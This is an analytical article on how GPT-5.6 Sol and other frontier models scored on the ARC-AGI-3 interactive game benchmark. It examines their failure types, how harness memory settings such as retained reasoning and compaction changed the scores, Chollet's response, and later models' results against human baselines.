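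The second figure comes from OpenAI, which used ARC Prize's gameplay logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure because it was explaining its own model's poor result at the time, but the estimate fits the other data. ARC Prize counted 1,614 completed levels in 340 sessions on the public games, or almost five per session, and a public game has just over seven levels on average. A player who finishes five of seven levels exactly at the baseline scores 15/28, or 54%. OpenAI's estimate is also within the 40% to 80% range that momom2 read off ARC Prize's graphs with help from Anthropic's model Claude.

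Romero's statement in The Algorithmic Bridge that "humans reliably score >90%" doesn't fit these records, and he gives no source for it. No public game has more than ten levels. In a ten-level game, a player who misses only the last level can score at most 45/55, or 82%, and the maximum is lower in a shorter game, so the 197 attempts that ended early, 58% of the total, all scored below 90%. Players who finish also have to stay close to the baseline, because using 6% more actions on every level brings the score below 90%. The 90% figure describes a person who completes a game at about the median pace, which most testers did not do.

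The average tester's 48% should be compared with the 13.3% that Sol scored with the official harness, because both come from the public games. Sol's 7.78% comes from the semi-private games, which are harder for people too, so the average tester probably scored less than 48% on those.

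## How GPT-5.6 played the games

ARC-AGI-3 records the model's actions in every run, along with any reasoning the model returns. Before GPT-5.6 came out, ARC Prize studied 160 recordings of two older models playing the public games. The models were GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. Their mistakes help show what Sol did differently in July.

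ARC Prize wrote down the correct strategy for each game and had two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, compare the models' reasoning with it. The agents then looked for patterns across games and between the two models, and a person checked the findings. ARC Prize sorted the failures into three types. It says the first was the most common but gives no counts, so the examples below illustrate each type but don't show how often it occurred.

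### Three types of failure

In the most common type of failure, a model saw correctly what an action did but never turned it into a useful rule. In the public game cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a target in the top left corner. By its fourth action, Opus knew that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container the right way and then dip it, and it scored 0%.

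Opus also scored 0% on cn04. By step 23 it had found the right technique, rotating a piece and then placing it, but it was wrongly trying to make whole shapes overlap. By step 60 it was mistaking meaningless changes in the top row of the screen for progress.

The second type of failure is mistaking the game for a familiar one. Both models kept explaining the games in terms of Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and others from their training data. GPT-5.5 approached cd82 as a sand simulation, or as Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading one colour across a board. In ls20, the player has to make a key match the goal. GPT-5.5 treated it as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and scored 0%.

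When a new game looked slightly like an old one, the models inferred a whole set of rules from the resemblance and wasted actions testing them. People also compare new games with old ones, and this is often sensible, but the models were relying on cultural knowledge that ARC Prize had kept out of the games.

In the third type, a model finished a level without learning how the game worked. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported the active character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level requires the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus clicked on each target to "fill" it and never recovered.

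Opus scored 2.04% on ka59. The first level of a seven-level game is worth 1/28 of the total, or 3.57%, so Opus earned about 57% of the credit for that level. The scoring formula implies a human baseline of about 28 actions, so Opus was not much slower than a typical person, and no one could have detected its mistake from the level score.

Opus failed differently in the game ar25. It realised by step 4 that movements were mirrored, and it completed the first level. At step 227, on the second level, it discovered that the player can also move the axis of reflection. It then invented rules about punching holes and needing a flip. It scored 0.15%. The first of eight levels is worth 1/36 of the game's score, so if all the credit came from that level, Opus needed more than four times as many actions as the human baseline, despite understanding the main rule almost at once.

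ARC Prize's records of human players help to show which of these failures are surprising:

| Game | Model and its score | People who finished the game | People who completed at least one level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cd82 | Opus 4.7, 0% | 8 of 11 | at least 10 |
| cn04 | Opus 4.7, 0% | 6 of 12 | at least 10 |
| ls20 | GPT-5.5, 0% | 6 of 13 | at least 10 |
| ar25 | Opus 4.7, 0.15% | 5 of 10 | 9 |
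| ka59 | Opus 4.7, 2.04% | 3 of 10 | 7 |

On ka59, two of the ten people also got stuck after the first level, and three never finished it, so Opus did about as well as the less successful beginners. Its result on ar25 is much worse relative to the human players, nine of whom completed at least five levels.

### Wrong theories and too many theories

Opus and GPT-5.5 tended to fail in different ways. ARC Prize describes the difference in terms of compression, or reducing many observations to a short rule. Opus compressed its observations into a theory that was often wrong, then acted on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any theory.

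On ar25, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect, as Opus did, but kept returning to other ideas, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. On ka59, it correctly identified two target outlines and a second character that the player can switch to, but it never committed to this reading. Opus had a worse theory but completed the first level because it acted on that theory.

Neither habit was clearly better. GPT-5.5 had the higher official score, but only by 0.25 percentage points over 55 games. A model would gain about that much by completing the first level of four seven-level games at the human pace.

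The contrast may also be partly due to the way ARC Prize obtained GPT-5.5's reasoning. The model didn't return any in the ordinary test, so the foundation ran it separately in an "analysis mode" meant to elicit more explicit descriptions of how it interpreted the game and what it planned to try next. A model that has to keep explaining its interpretation will probably offer more interpretations. The official score of 0.43% comes from the ordinary test, so the recordings show GPT-5.5 playing under somewhat different conditions.

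### What Sol did better

ARC Prize analysed Sol's games in July, and Romero quotes the findings in The Algorithmic Bridge. Sol was the first frontier model to beat an ARC-AGI-3 game in a verified run. The full evaluation at max effort cost close to $20,000. If that covered the 55 semi-private games, each game cost about $360. ARC Prize's human testers cost about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

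Romero doesn't name the game that Sol beat, but it was probably a public one. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported later that month that Claude Opus 5 had solved five previously unsolved games, bringing the number of solved public games to six. This means one public game had already been solved, which is consistent with Sol's win.

Sol scored 13.3% on the 25 public games, and a single win accounts for at most four of those percentage points. If Sol beat only one game, it averaged at least 9.7% on the other 24. Completing the first two levels of a seven-level game at the human pace earns 10.7%, so an average of 9.7% is about what one would expect from a model that often gets through the early levels and then stops. A few much longer runs and many complete failures could produce the same average.

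ARC Prize says Sol did better than other models because "it correctly orients itself in a new environment first", not because it carries out its moves better. Sol almost always worked out a game's core mechanics, which other models often failed to do. It therefore mostly avoided the first two types of failure in the earlier study.

According to ARC Prize, Sol lost because of failures in planning or execution. It can handle a short chain of inferences, but with longer chains it "can't compose what it's learned into a working plan". This weakness lowers its score a lot because later levels count the most, and they usually add few new facts about how the controls work. Instead, they require the player to combine what earlier levels introduced, as level 5 of ls20 does. A model can therefore understand most of a game and still score low.

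### The parked tile in lp85

Sol's play in lp85 is the most detailed example Romero reproduces from the analysis. The game has eight levels, in which the player clicks to move tiles along horizontal tracks and around a vertical loop.

At one point Sol wrote that the horizontal tracks were independent and that it would move the lower of two tiles one step to the right, because "then the vertical loop can move the upper tile without disturbing it". It then clicked at coordinates 48, 37.

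Sol needs to move only the upper tile, but the vertical loop would move both. Sol first has to slide the lower tile sideways off the loop, which leaves the upper one in place because the horizontal tracks are independent. The loop can then move the upper tile alone. If the lower tile was already in the right column, Sol will have to bring it back afterwards.

Sol had to know how the tracks worked, predict an unwanted side effect, and order two moves to avoid it. The first move doesn't bring the board visibly closer to a solution and may even take a tile further from its target, so a player who always chose the move that seemed to make the most immediate progress would probably miss it. Opus made that kind of mistake in cn04, where it chased signs of progress in the top row.

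Parking a tile to make the next move safe is planning, if only a short way ahead, so the note also counts against the simplest version of ARC Prize's conclusion, that Sol could understand but not plan. We can't tell from the note whether Sol finished the level.

### Sol, Terra and Luna

The two smaller models, Luna and Terra, scored 0.18% and 0.8%. From the previous generation, Opus 4.7 matched Luna's score, and GPT-5.5 scored between Luna and Terra.

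The shortest games in the public set have six levels, and the first level carries 4.76% of the weight in those games. If the hidden games are no shorter, a model that completed only the first level of all 55 games could score at most 4.76%. Sol scored 7.78%, so it must have completed later levels in at least some games. Terra could have reached its score by completing only the first level of twelve or thirteen seven-level games at the human pace, and Luna could have reached its score with about three.

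It is harder to say why the smaller models stopped so early, because a model gets zero for an unfinished level whether it misreads the board or reads it correctly but forgets its plan. ARC Prize's remarks about planning concern Sol. Finding out whether Terra and Luna failed at the same point or earlier would require recordings of their games.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either. According to Romero, OpenAI said in its launch livestream that Sol had "autonomously post-trained" Luna, meaning Sol carried out the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The models may therefore differ in training as well as size. Still, all three are from the same company and generation, and the smaller two do nearly as well as Sol on several tests of office work and programming, so the games show a difference between the models that those tests mostly don't measure.

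### A problem with planning or with memory?

ARC Prize had good evidence that Sol understood many of the games. In notes like the one in lp85, Sol predicts what particular moves will do, and the recording shows whether the prediction comes true. The evidence about planning is less direct, because a recording can show that Sol stated the right mechanic and then played badly, but not whether it failed to think of a plan or thought of one and lost track of it.

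ARC Prize later found that frontier models play at about human efficiency once they understand a game, which makes the diagnosis less certain. Sol seemed to understand the mechanics in July but still couldn't finish most games. Both can be true if Sol's understanding was only partial. It might have known what each control did without knowing how they interacted, which would look like a planning failure on a level that depended on the interaction.

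Sol may also have misread the board more often than its notes suggest. It received each frame as 4,096 numbers, and getting one object's position wrong can make a plan fail even when the player knows all the rules. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) is subtitled "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". The model in the paper's full runs on the public games had compressed weights, ran on a local server, and was given a map and separate memory for its goal, plan, hypotheses and findings. OpenAI doesn't release Sol's weights, so this was another model, and the runs can't settle what went wrong with Sol.

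The most serious alternative explanation is limited memory. In Sol's games, OpenAI also saw that the model spent a long time on each action and made little progress. It then found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its recent moves and the short notes that went with them, but it had to work out the rest again on each turn.

This kind of forgetting would damage planning much more than perception. The harness sends a fresh frame every turn, so Sol can look at the board again and recognise the pieces, but the board doesn't show Sol's plan. In lp85, a parked tile looks just like a misplaced one unless the player remembers why it is there. Sol had written down the reason in that case, but a longer plan leaves more to record, and Sol had no warning that its private reasoning was about to disappear.

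A simple calculation shows why long plans would suffer most. Suppose Sol has a 95% chance each turn of reconstructing its plan from the previous turn. A plan of five actions requires four reconstructions and survives 81% of the time. A plan of 30 actions requires 29 and survives only 23% of the time. The 95% is invented, but longer plans would be less likely to survive at any figure below 100%. ARC Prize saw this pattern in Sol's games, where it succeeded on short chains of actions and failed on long ones.

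Forgetting might explain some of the earlier failures as well. GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what game it was playing, as one would expect from a model that has to interpret the game anew each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, which leaves room for at most 42 frames. If the same limit applied to Opus, the frames from which it learned about mirrored movement in ar25 had been deleted long before it discovered the movable axis at step 227. But forgetting doesn't explain Opus's trouble with ka59. It held on to a false theory from the first level, and a better memory could have made it hold on even longer.

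OpenAI tested the idea by letting Sol keep its reasoning and by summarising old messages instead of deleting them. A video in OpenAI's post shows Sol using these settings to solve all six levels of a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI chose that game for its demonstration, so it is probably one of Sol's better results. Sol's average on the public games rose to 38.3%, so forgetting had lowered its score considerably, but it still failed often after OpenAI fixed the problem.

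*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* tested an older model, GPT-5.4, as a coding agent in eight settings, which varied how the agent had to represent and check its theory of a game and how much it reasoned. GPT-5.4 completed every level of ar25 in seven of the eight settings, and it did the same on cd82. Opus 4.7 had scored close to nothing on both games. A coding agent has tools that the official harness doesn't provide, so better memory may be only part of the reason GPT-5.4 did better. On ka59, GPT-5.4 left one to three levels unsolved in every setting.

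## How the test software changed the score

ARC Prize measured Sol's 7.78% with deliberately plain software, which it now calls the Standard harness and uses for every company's model. The harness gives the model no tools, and the model has to keep track of a game in the notes it writes beside its moves. On 29 July 2026, twenty days after the launch, OpenAI reported that Sol's score on the public games almost tripled when it switched on two memory settings from its own API.

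### What Sol could remember

A language model retains nothing between one request and the next, so it knows about earlier turns only if the harness sends them again.

In an official run, Sol received a new frame and a record of the game so far on each turn. It reasoned in private, then replied with an action and a brief note. The harness added the reply to the record and discarded the reasoning. On the next turn, Sol could read that it had clicked on a particular cell, and perhaps a line about why, but not the plan behind the click or any explanations it had rejected.

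The test software also used rolling truncation, which deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters and left Sol with a record of at most 42 frames.

That is a small part of a game. In ls20, the human baseline is 22 actions for the first level and 123 for the second. At that pace, a model would begin to lose its record of the first level about 20 actions into the second, and would have lost all of it after about 40, with about 80 actions still to go. The second level no longer shows the white frames that light up when the key matches the goal, so the model would lose the best clue to the game's main rule while it still had to apply that rule.

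A model could get around this by using its notes. Each reply carried over whole to the next turn, so the model could write its rules and plans there and copy them forward before the harness deleted the old ones. Sol's notes were brief and left out most of the reasoning behind its moves. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model whose notes ARC Prize singled out for their precision, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, so a high score is possible with the plain setup. But a model does better with that setup if it knows in advance which thoughts will be useful later.

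None of this could affect Sol's scores on the two older ARC tests. In those tests, ARC Prize gives the model a puzzle and the model returns a finished grid, so there are no earlier turns to lose.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI looked into the harness because the low score didn't fit with how Sol played other games. Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, completed the first stages of the puzzle game Baba Is You, and won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after Sol's knowledge cutoff. These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because there are many Pokémon guides online, Slay the Spire's rules are printed on its cards, and OpenAI doesn't compare Sol's moves with a person's. Still, they show that Sol could make progress through a long game when it ran in other software.

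OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning left in the conversation and runs them the same way in ChatGPT and Codex. For its rerun of ARC-AGI-3, it rebuilt the harness on the Responses API, its current developer interface, which offers the same features.

With retained reasoning, the program sends the ID of the previous response with each new frame, which gives Sol access to its earlier reasoning. OpenAI noticed that Sol then needed less thought for each move, since it could build on that reasoning, and that it learned more over the course of a game and followed more coherent strategies.

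Compaction replaces rolling truncation. When a conversation grows too long, the system summarises it and the model continues from the summary. A summary also loses detail, and a rule it leaves out is as hard to recover as one in a deleted message. But it can reduce dozens of frames to the one thing they showed, such as what a certain tile does. OpenAI says compaction also helps because rolling truncation keeps the conversation close to its limit for much of a game, and a fuller context window can make a model perform slightly worse.

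| Point in the game | Standard harness | OpenAI's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After a move | Keeps the move and the note, discards the reasoning | Keeps the move, the note and the reasoning |
| Start of the next turn | Sol has to interpret the game again | Sol continues from its earlier reasoning |
| Conversation reaches the limit | Deletes the oldest messages | Summarises the conversation |
| Rest of a long game | Context stays nearly full | Context shrinks with each summary, then fills again |

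OpenAI kept almost the same limit, 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters, although Sol's full context window is six times that size. Most of the text is grids, which take about one token per character, so both versions had room for a similar number of frames. A token of ordinary English covers several characters, so notes and reasoning had somewhat more space in OpenAI's version. Extra space is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gain.

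### The results of the rerun

On the 25 public games, Sol at max effort scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with both settings on, while producing about a sixth as many output tokens. The gain of 25 percentage points equals full credit on about six more games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games, so Sol's score rose from just over a quarter of that to about four-fifths.

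Chance could explain only a small part of the 25-point gain. ARC Prize scores each model on a single run, and OpenAI doesn't mention repeating its own. But OpenAI later told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

In OpenAI's demonstration video, Sol uses the new settings to complete all six levels of cd82, the game with the container and the paint. Most people who tried cd82 also finished it, and so did the older GPT-5.4 in most settings when it worked as a coding agent. One game out of 25 can add at most four points to the total score, so Sol must have improved on many others.

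OpenAI says it turned on retained reasoning and then added compaction, and that compaction raised the score while using fewer output tokens. It has published figures only for the two settings together.

The effects of retained reasoning and compaction probably depend on each other. Retained reasoning makes each turn longer, so the conversation reaches its limit sooner, and rolling truncation would then delete old reasoning along with old frames. Compaction without retained reasoning would have only frames, moves and short notes to summarise. To separate the effects, OpenAI would need a score for each of the four combinations of the two settings, and it has published two.

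### Comparing 38.3% with the official scores

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* soon compared Sol's new figure of 38.3% with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just scored. But OpenAI ran its own test on the public games, while ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 on the semi-private ones with its official harness. OpenAI couldn't have run the same test, because ARC Prize doesn't give the companies that sponsor it access to the semi-private games.

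*ARC-AGI-3* reports that the hidden games are harder than the public ones. But according to the current testing policy on ARC Prize's website, scores are expected to be higher on the semi-private set. Sol scored higher on the public games than on the hidden ones with the same harness, which fits the paper.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised Sol's public score much further with a harness built for these games, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. The researchers ran Sol at xhigh effort, then used max effort to repeat any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

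| Harness | Games | Sol's score | Tested by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Semi-private | 7.78% | ARC Prize |
| Standard | Public | 13.3% | ARC Prize |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | Public | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Built for ARC-AGI-3 | Public | 95.35% | Zeng and colleagues |

To compare Sol's improved performance with Opus 5's result, ARC Prize would have to test Sol on the semi-private games with OpenAI's settings, and there is no sign that it has done so. In September, ARC Prize introduced a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which retains reasoning and uses compaction, and reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with it. The announcement gives no Provider Adapter score for GPT-5.6. Three days later, TNW still cited Sol's 7.8% and pointed out that the comparable score for Astra was 62.7%, achieved with the Standard harness.

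ARC Prize hasn't explained why there was no retest. Money may have been a factor, since Sol's original evaluation cost close to $20,000 and the foundation's policy limits each run to $10,000, though the foundation hasn't always followed it. By September, there was also a newer OpenAI model to test.

The public results allow only a rough guess at how Sol would have scored in a semi-private retest. Its score would have risen to about 22% if the settings had multiplied it by the same factor as the public score, or to about 33% if they had added the same 25 points. Opus 5's 30.2% lies between these estimates, so OpenAI's experiment can't establish which model was better, even if its figures are accurate.

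### The case for a common harness

ARC Prize kept its harness plain because it wants the official leaderboard to show how close AI is to general intelligence, which *ARC-AGI-3* describes as the ability to deal with problems that a system wasn't specifically designed or trained for. A harness can interfere with measuring this. Its designers may know the public games and build in ways to solve them. Even if they have never seen a game, they can build in strategies that suit ARC-AGI-3 games in general, or choose tools that work well on them. The score then partly measures how clever the designers were. ARC Prize would rather test a model as it tests people, who arrive at its centre knowing nothing about the games.

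A common harness also makes scores easier to compare. If each company picked its own settings, a difference between two scores could come from the models or the settings. ARC Prize adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these minimal conditions.

Its main evidence comes from tests before the launch. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. A team at Duke University built one that let the model write Python code to search and process its history of actions. This harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but the model scored 0% on bp35 with or without it.

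*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that the format of the frames isn't what holds models back, because Opus 4.6 could solve tr87 through the same interface once it had the right strategy. This is good evidence, at least for tr87. The paper also concludes that custom harnesses are a poor measure of progress towards AGI, because their success on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to new ones.

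The two examples don't fully support the second conclusion. The Duke team hadn't built its harness around tr87, so its score of 97.1% there shows that a harness can work on an unseen game. The harness helped enormously on tr87 and not at all on bp35, which is one of the public games that people found hardest to finish. ARC Prize describes the results as extremely uneven, but it gives figures for only these two games, so it's unclear how often the harness helped.

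The tr87 result also lends some support to OpenAI's complaint. The Duke harness dealt largely with memory. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that a simple rolling window of frames soon uses up a model's context, and the harness avoided this by letting the model look up what it needed. Code can do more than retrieve old frames, so better memory may not explain the whole jump from 0% to 97.1%. But ARC Prize knew before the launch that managing context was a central difficulty of its test.

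The comparison with human testers also favours OpenAI on retained reasoning. ARC Prize says it tries to test people and AI under the same procedure, so that neither gets extra information. A person playing ls20 remembers what they were thinking one move ago, but the official harness did not keep Sol's reasoning between moves. Keeping it therefore makes the model's conditions more like a person's. A code interpreter makes them less alike, since the human testers had no interpreter or scratch pad. By ARC Prize's own principles, there is a good argument for letting a model keep its reasoning while still denying it custom tools.

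### Chollet's reply

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, made a similar distinction when he replied to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general API settings as long as a company made them available to every API user and hadn't developed them for ARC-AGI-3. Retained reasoning and compaction meet both conditions, but the harness that Zeng and colleagues built does not.

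The change fit the testing policy in *ARC-AGI-3*, which had already said that the official leaderboard would test models through general-purpose APIs. The paper also predicted that the best ideas from outside harnesses would become part of the companies' own systems. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps. The technique began outside OpenAI and later became part of o1. If a company builds memory management into its API, ARC Prize has little reason to treat it as outside help.

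Chollet acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported. In its post, OpenAI reports the settings clearly but the cost less clearly. It states that Sol used a sixth of the output tokens, but gives no price for either run and no figure for input tokens, which it also charges for. Input tokens can add up in a game where each request may include dozens of frames.

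The Decoder interprets Chollet's reply as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. That interpretation is reasonable, but in the remarks it quotes, Chollet called the settings legitimate without saying that the original test was wrong.

Chollet also mentioned "a lot of back and forth with OpenAI" about how to test its models, particularly about compaction, and welcomed the company's progress towards an answer. OpenAI's post describes the company as puzzled by its low scores until it examined the harness. Chollet's remarks make the discovery seem less sudden, and OpenAI does say that it had met the problem before, on another public benchmark whose harness dropped the model's reasoning. Chollet's quoted remarks don't make clear whether the discussions about compaction began before ARC Prize tested Sol.

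The Decoder reported one unresolved complaint, that ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older "OpenAI-style completions API" that lacked features already available in the API for Claude. OpenAI advises developers to use its Responses API instead of its legacy Chat Completions API, but it doesn't state in its post which one the official harness used. OpenAI had to rebuild the harness on the Responses API, which suggests that ARC Prize had used something else.

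If the complaint is correct, ARC Prize's harness was less neutral than it looked. The same software can give two models different amounts of memory if one company's interface preserves reasoning and the other's doesn't. Part of the gap between Sol's 7.78% and Opus 5's 30.2% would then come from the interfaces. ARC Prize would have to run both models on the hidden games with equivalent memory to find out how much.

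## How later models scored on the same test

Sol held the record for fifteen days. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, almost four times Sol's score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 2 September, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the newer Provider Adapter. By mid-November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all had models above 97%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%.

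| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 96.37% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.09% |
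| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's dated list gives one score per model without naming the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the Standard scores for Gemini 4 Argon, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and puts Fable 5.2 first on that harness with 81.2%. Any higher official score must therefore come from the Provider Adapter, including Fable 5.2's own 97.72% and the scores of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon.

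Opus 5 might have scored higher than 30.16% with more testing time. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the foundation ran the games only at high effort because the testing window was short. Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% at the same effort level.

Sol may not have been in the lead in July. The Decoder reports that, according to ARC Prize, Anthropic's "Fable-class" models scored around 20%. The dated list has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5, but if Fable 5 was one of those models, a model from June was already well ahead of Sol. Opus 5 would then have improved on Anthropic's previous best by about ten points.

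### Two official harnesses

The Provider Adapter lets a model use its maker's own versions of retained reasoning and compaction, the two features that OpenAI had turned on for its July rerun of Sol. ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the adapter passes back.

ARC Prize now reports scores from both the Standard harness, to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter, to show how well a model can do with the memory its maker designed for it. An adapter score therefore depends partly on the company's software, although any paying developer can use the same features.

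The choice of harness changes the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about two points higher than Fable 5.2 with the adapter but eleven points lower without it. When the models have to rely on their notes instead of the adapter, Fable 5.2's score drops by 16.5 points, GPT-6.2 Astra's by about 30, and Gemini 4 Argon's by nearly 48.

### How much memory helped Astra

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at all six levels of reasoning effort with both harnesses:

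| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

*Costs rounded to the nearest $100.*

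With the adapter, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference to the score. Astra scored 96.7% with no reasoning, 34 points more than at max effort in the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. A model that keeps losing its earlier work has to reason much more on each turn to make up for it.

The scores in the adapter column can't be used to rank the effort levels, because they are too close together and each comes from a single run. The headline figure of 99.9% is the highest of the six scores. TNW found that the draft announcement OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, which matches the run at max effort, while the published version gave 99.99%.

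Strangely, Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with reasoning effort set to none as it did with low effort. One possible explanation is that a model with no private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking moves into private reasoning, which the harness discards.

OpenAI published only a combined result for retained reasoning and compaction, but the scores at the "none" setting may also help separate their effects. If Astra does no private reasoning at this setting, the adapter has none to retain, so the gain from 35.2% to 96.7% must come from compaction or some other difference between the two interfaces. In that case, deleting old messages may have hurt models at least as much as discarding their reasoning.

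More thinking also made the adapter runs cheaper at every step from none to max, probably because a model that thinks longer needs fewer moves, and each move requires another request full of grids. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. That figure covers only games that Astra could solve even with poor memory, which were 167 of 480 combinations if ARC Prize ran every effort level on all 80 public and semi-private games.

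Memory and a better model both contributed to the rise in score from Sol to Astra. At max effort, Sol scored 7.78% in the Standard harness and Astra scored 98.6% with the adapter, a difference of about 91 points. Switching from Sol to Astra in the Standard harness added 55 of those points, and the adapter added the other 36.

Counting the memory before the change of model gives a different split. With OpenAI's settings, Sol would have scored very roughly 22% to 33% on the semi-private games, so memory would account for 14 to 25 points of the rise and the new model for 66 to 77. The order matters because Astra gained more from the same kind of memory than Sol did, but the change of model accounts for more than half of the rise in either order.

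### How Opus 5 and Astra played

Sol usually understood a game's controls but failed to combine them into a long plan. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore, plan and carry out its plans more independently. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten before, four of them at or above the human level.

Opus 5 also translated the games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize hadn't seen a model do before. If the mirror line runs down column *m*, for instance, an object in column *x* has its image in column 2*m* − *x*. A player who has the equation can calculate where an object and its image will end up before moving either, and what will happen if the mirror line moves. Opus 4.7 had needed 227 steps just to discover that the mirror line in ar25 can move.

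Astra described whole games in its own shorthand. In the public game s5i5, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists three changes, in order, to the mechanisms of colours 8 and 10. Another note pairs each control with the cell to click, and a third records the level, a rotation and the length of each mechanism. In wa30, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". "Empty" means that the player is carrying nothing, so Astra knew that the player can carry things. By contrast, the coding agent that failed the second level of wa30 had believed that it was pushing boxes.

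ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's more precise and denser. Sol's note about the parked tile in lp85 explained one move in a sentence of English. Astra's notes record the state of the board and the next several moves, so it can start the next turn from the plan. This matters most late in a game, because the Standard harness keeps at most 42 frames. The note from wa30 comes from frame 708.

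With the adapter at max effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Most of this advantage doesn't show in its score because level scores are capped. However, the baseline comes from testers who had no reason to limit their actions.

Astra built its own tools for each game when ARC Prize let it run code in a research harness called PRO-LONG. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it started with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against the board. The human testers had no such help, and ARC Prize keeps these results separate from the official ones.

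### Models that still score near zero

Most other companies' models did no better than Sol. ARC Prize's list has fifteen new ARC-AGI-3 scores from 2 September to 20 November. Six are above 96% and six are below 6%, with only three in between. Two of the models have nearly the same score on ARC-AGI-2 and very different scores on ARC-AGI-3:

| Model | Company | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
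| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | DeepSeek | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 61.3% | 2.82% |

Inkling 2 Small scored two points below Sonnet 5.5 on the static puzzles and 70 points below it on the games. Some of the 70-point gap could come from memory, because the harness used for these five scores is unknown. If Sonnet 5.5 had the adapter and Inkling 2 Small didn't, the comparison would be unfair. The adapter raised Astra's score by 36 to 80 points, depending on the effort level.

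The leading models can be compared more directly because their Standard scores come from the same software. Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are within five points of each other on ARC-AGI-2, but they range from 49.8% to 81.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness. The ARC-AGI-3 games therefore still distinguish between the best models, as long as the models have to manage their own notes.

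### The offline competition

ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition for open-source programs, which play without internet access on limited hardware. Its final ranking uses the fully private games. Faisal reports that the results came out on 4 December and that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 went unclaimed.

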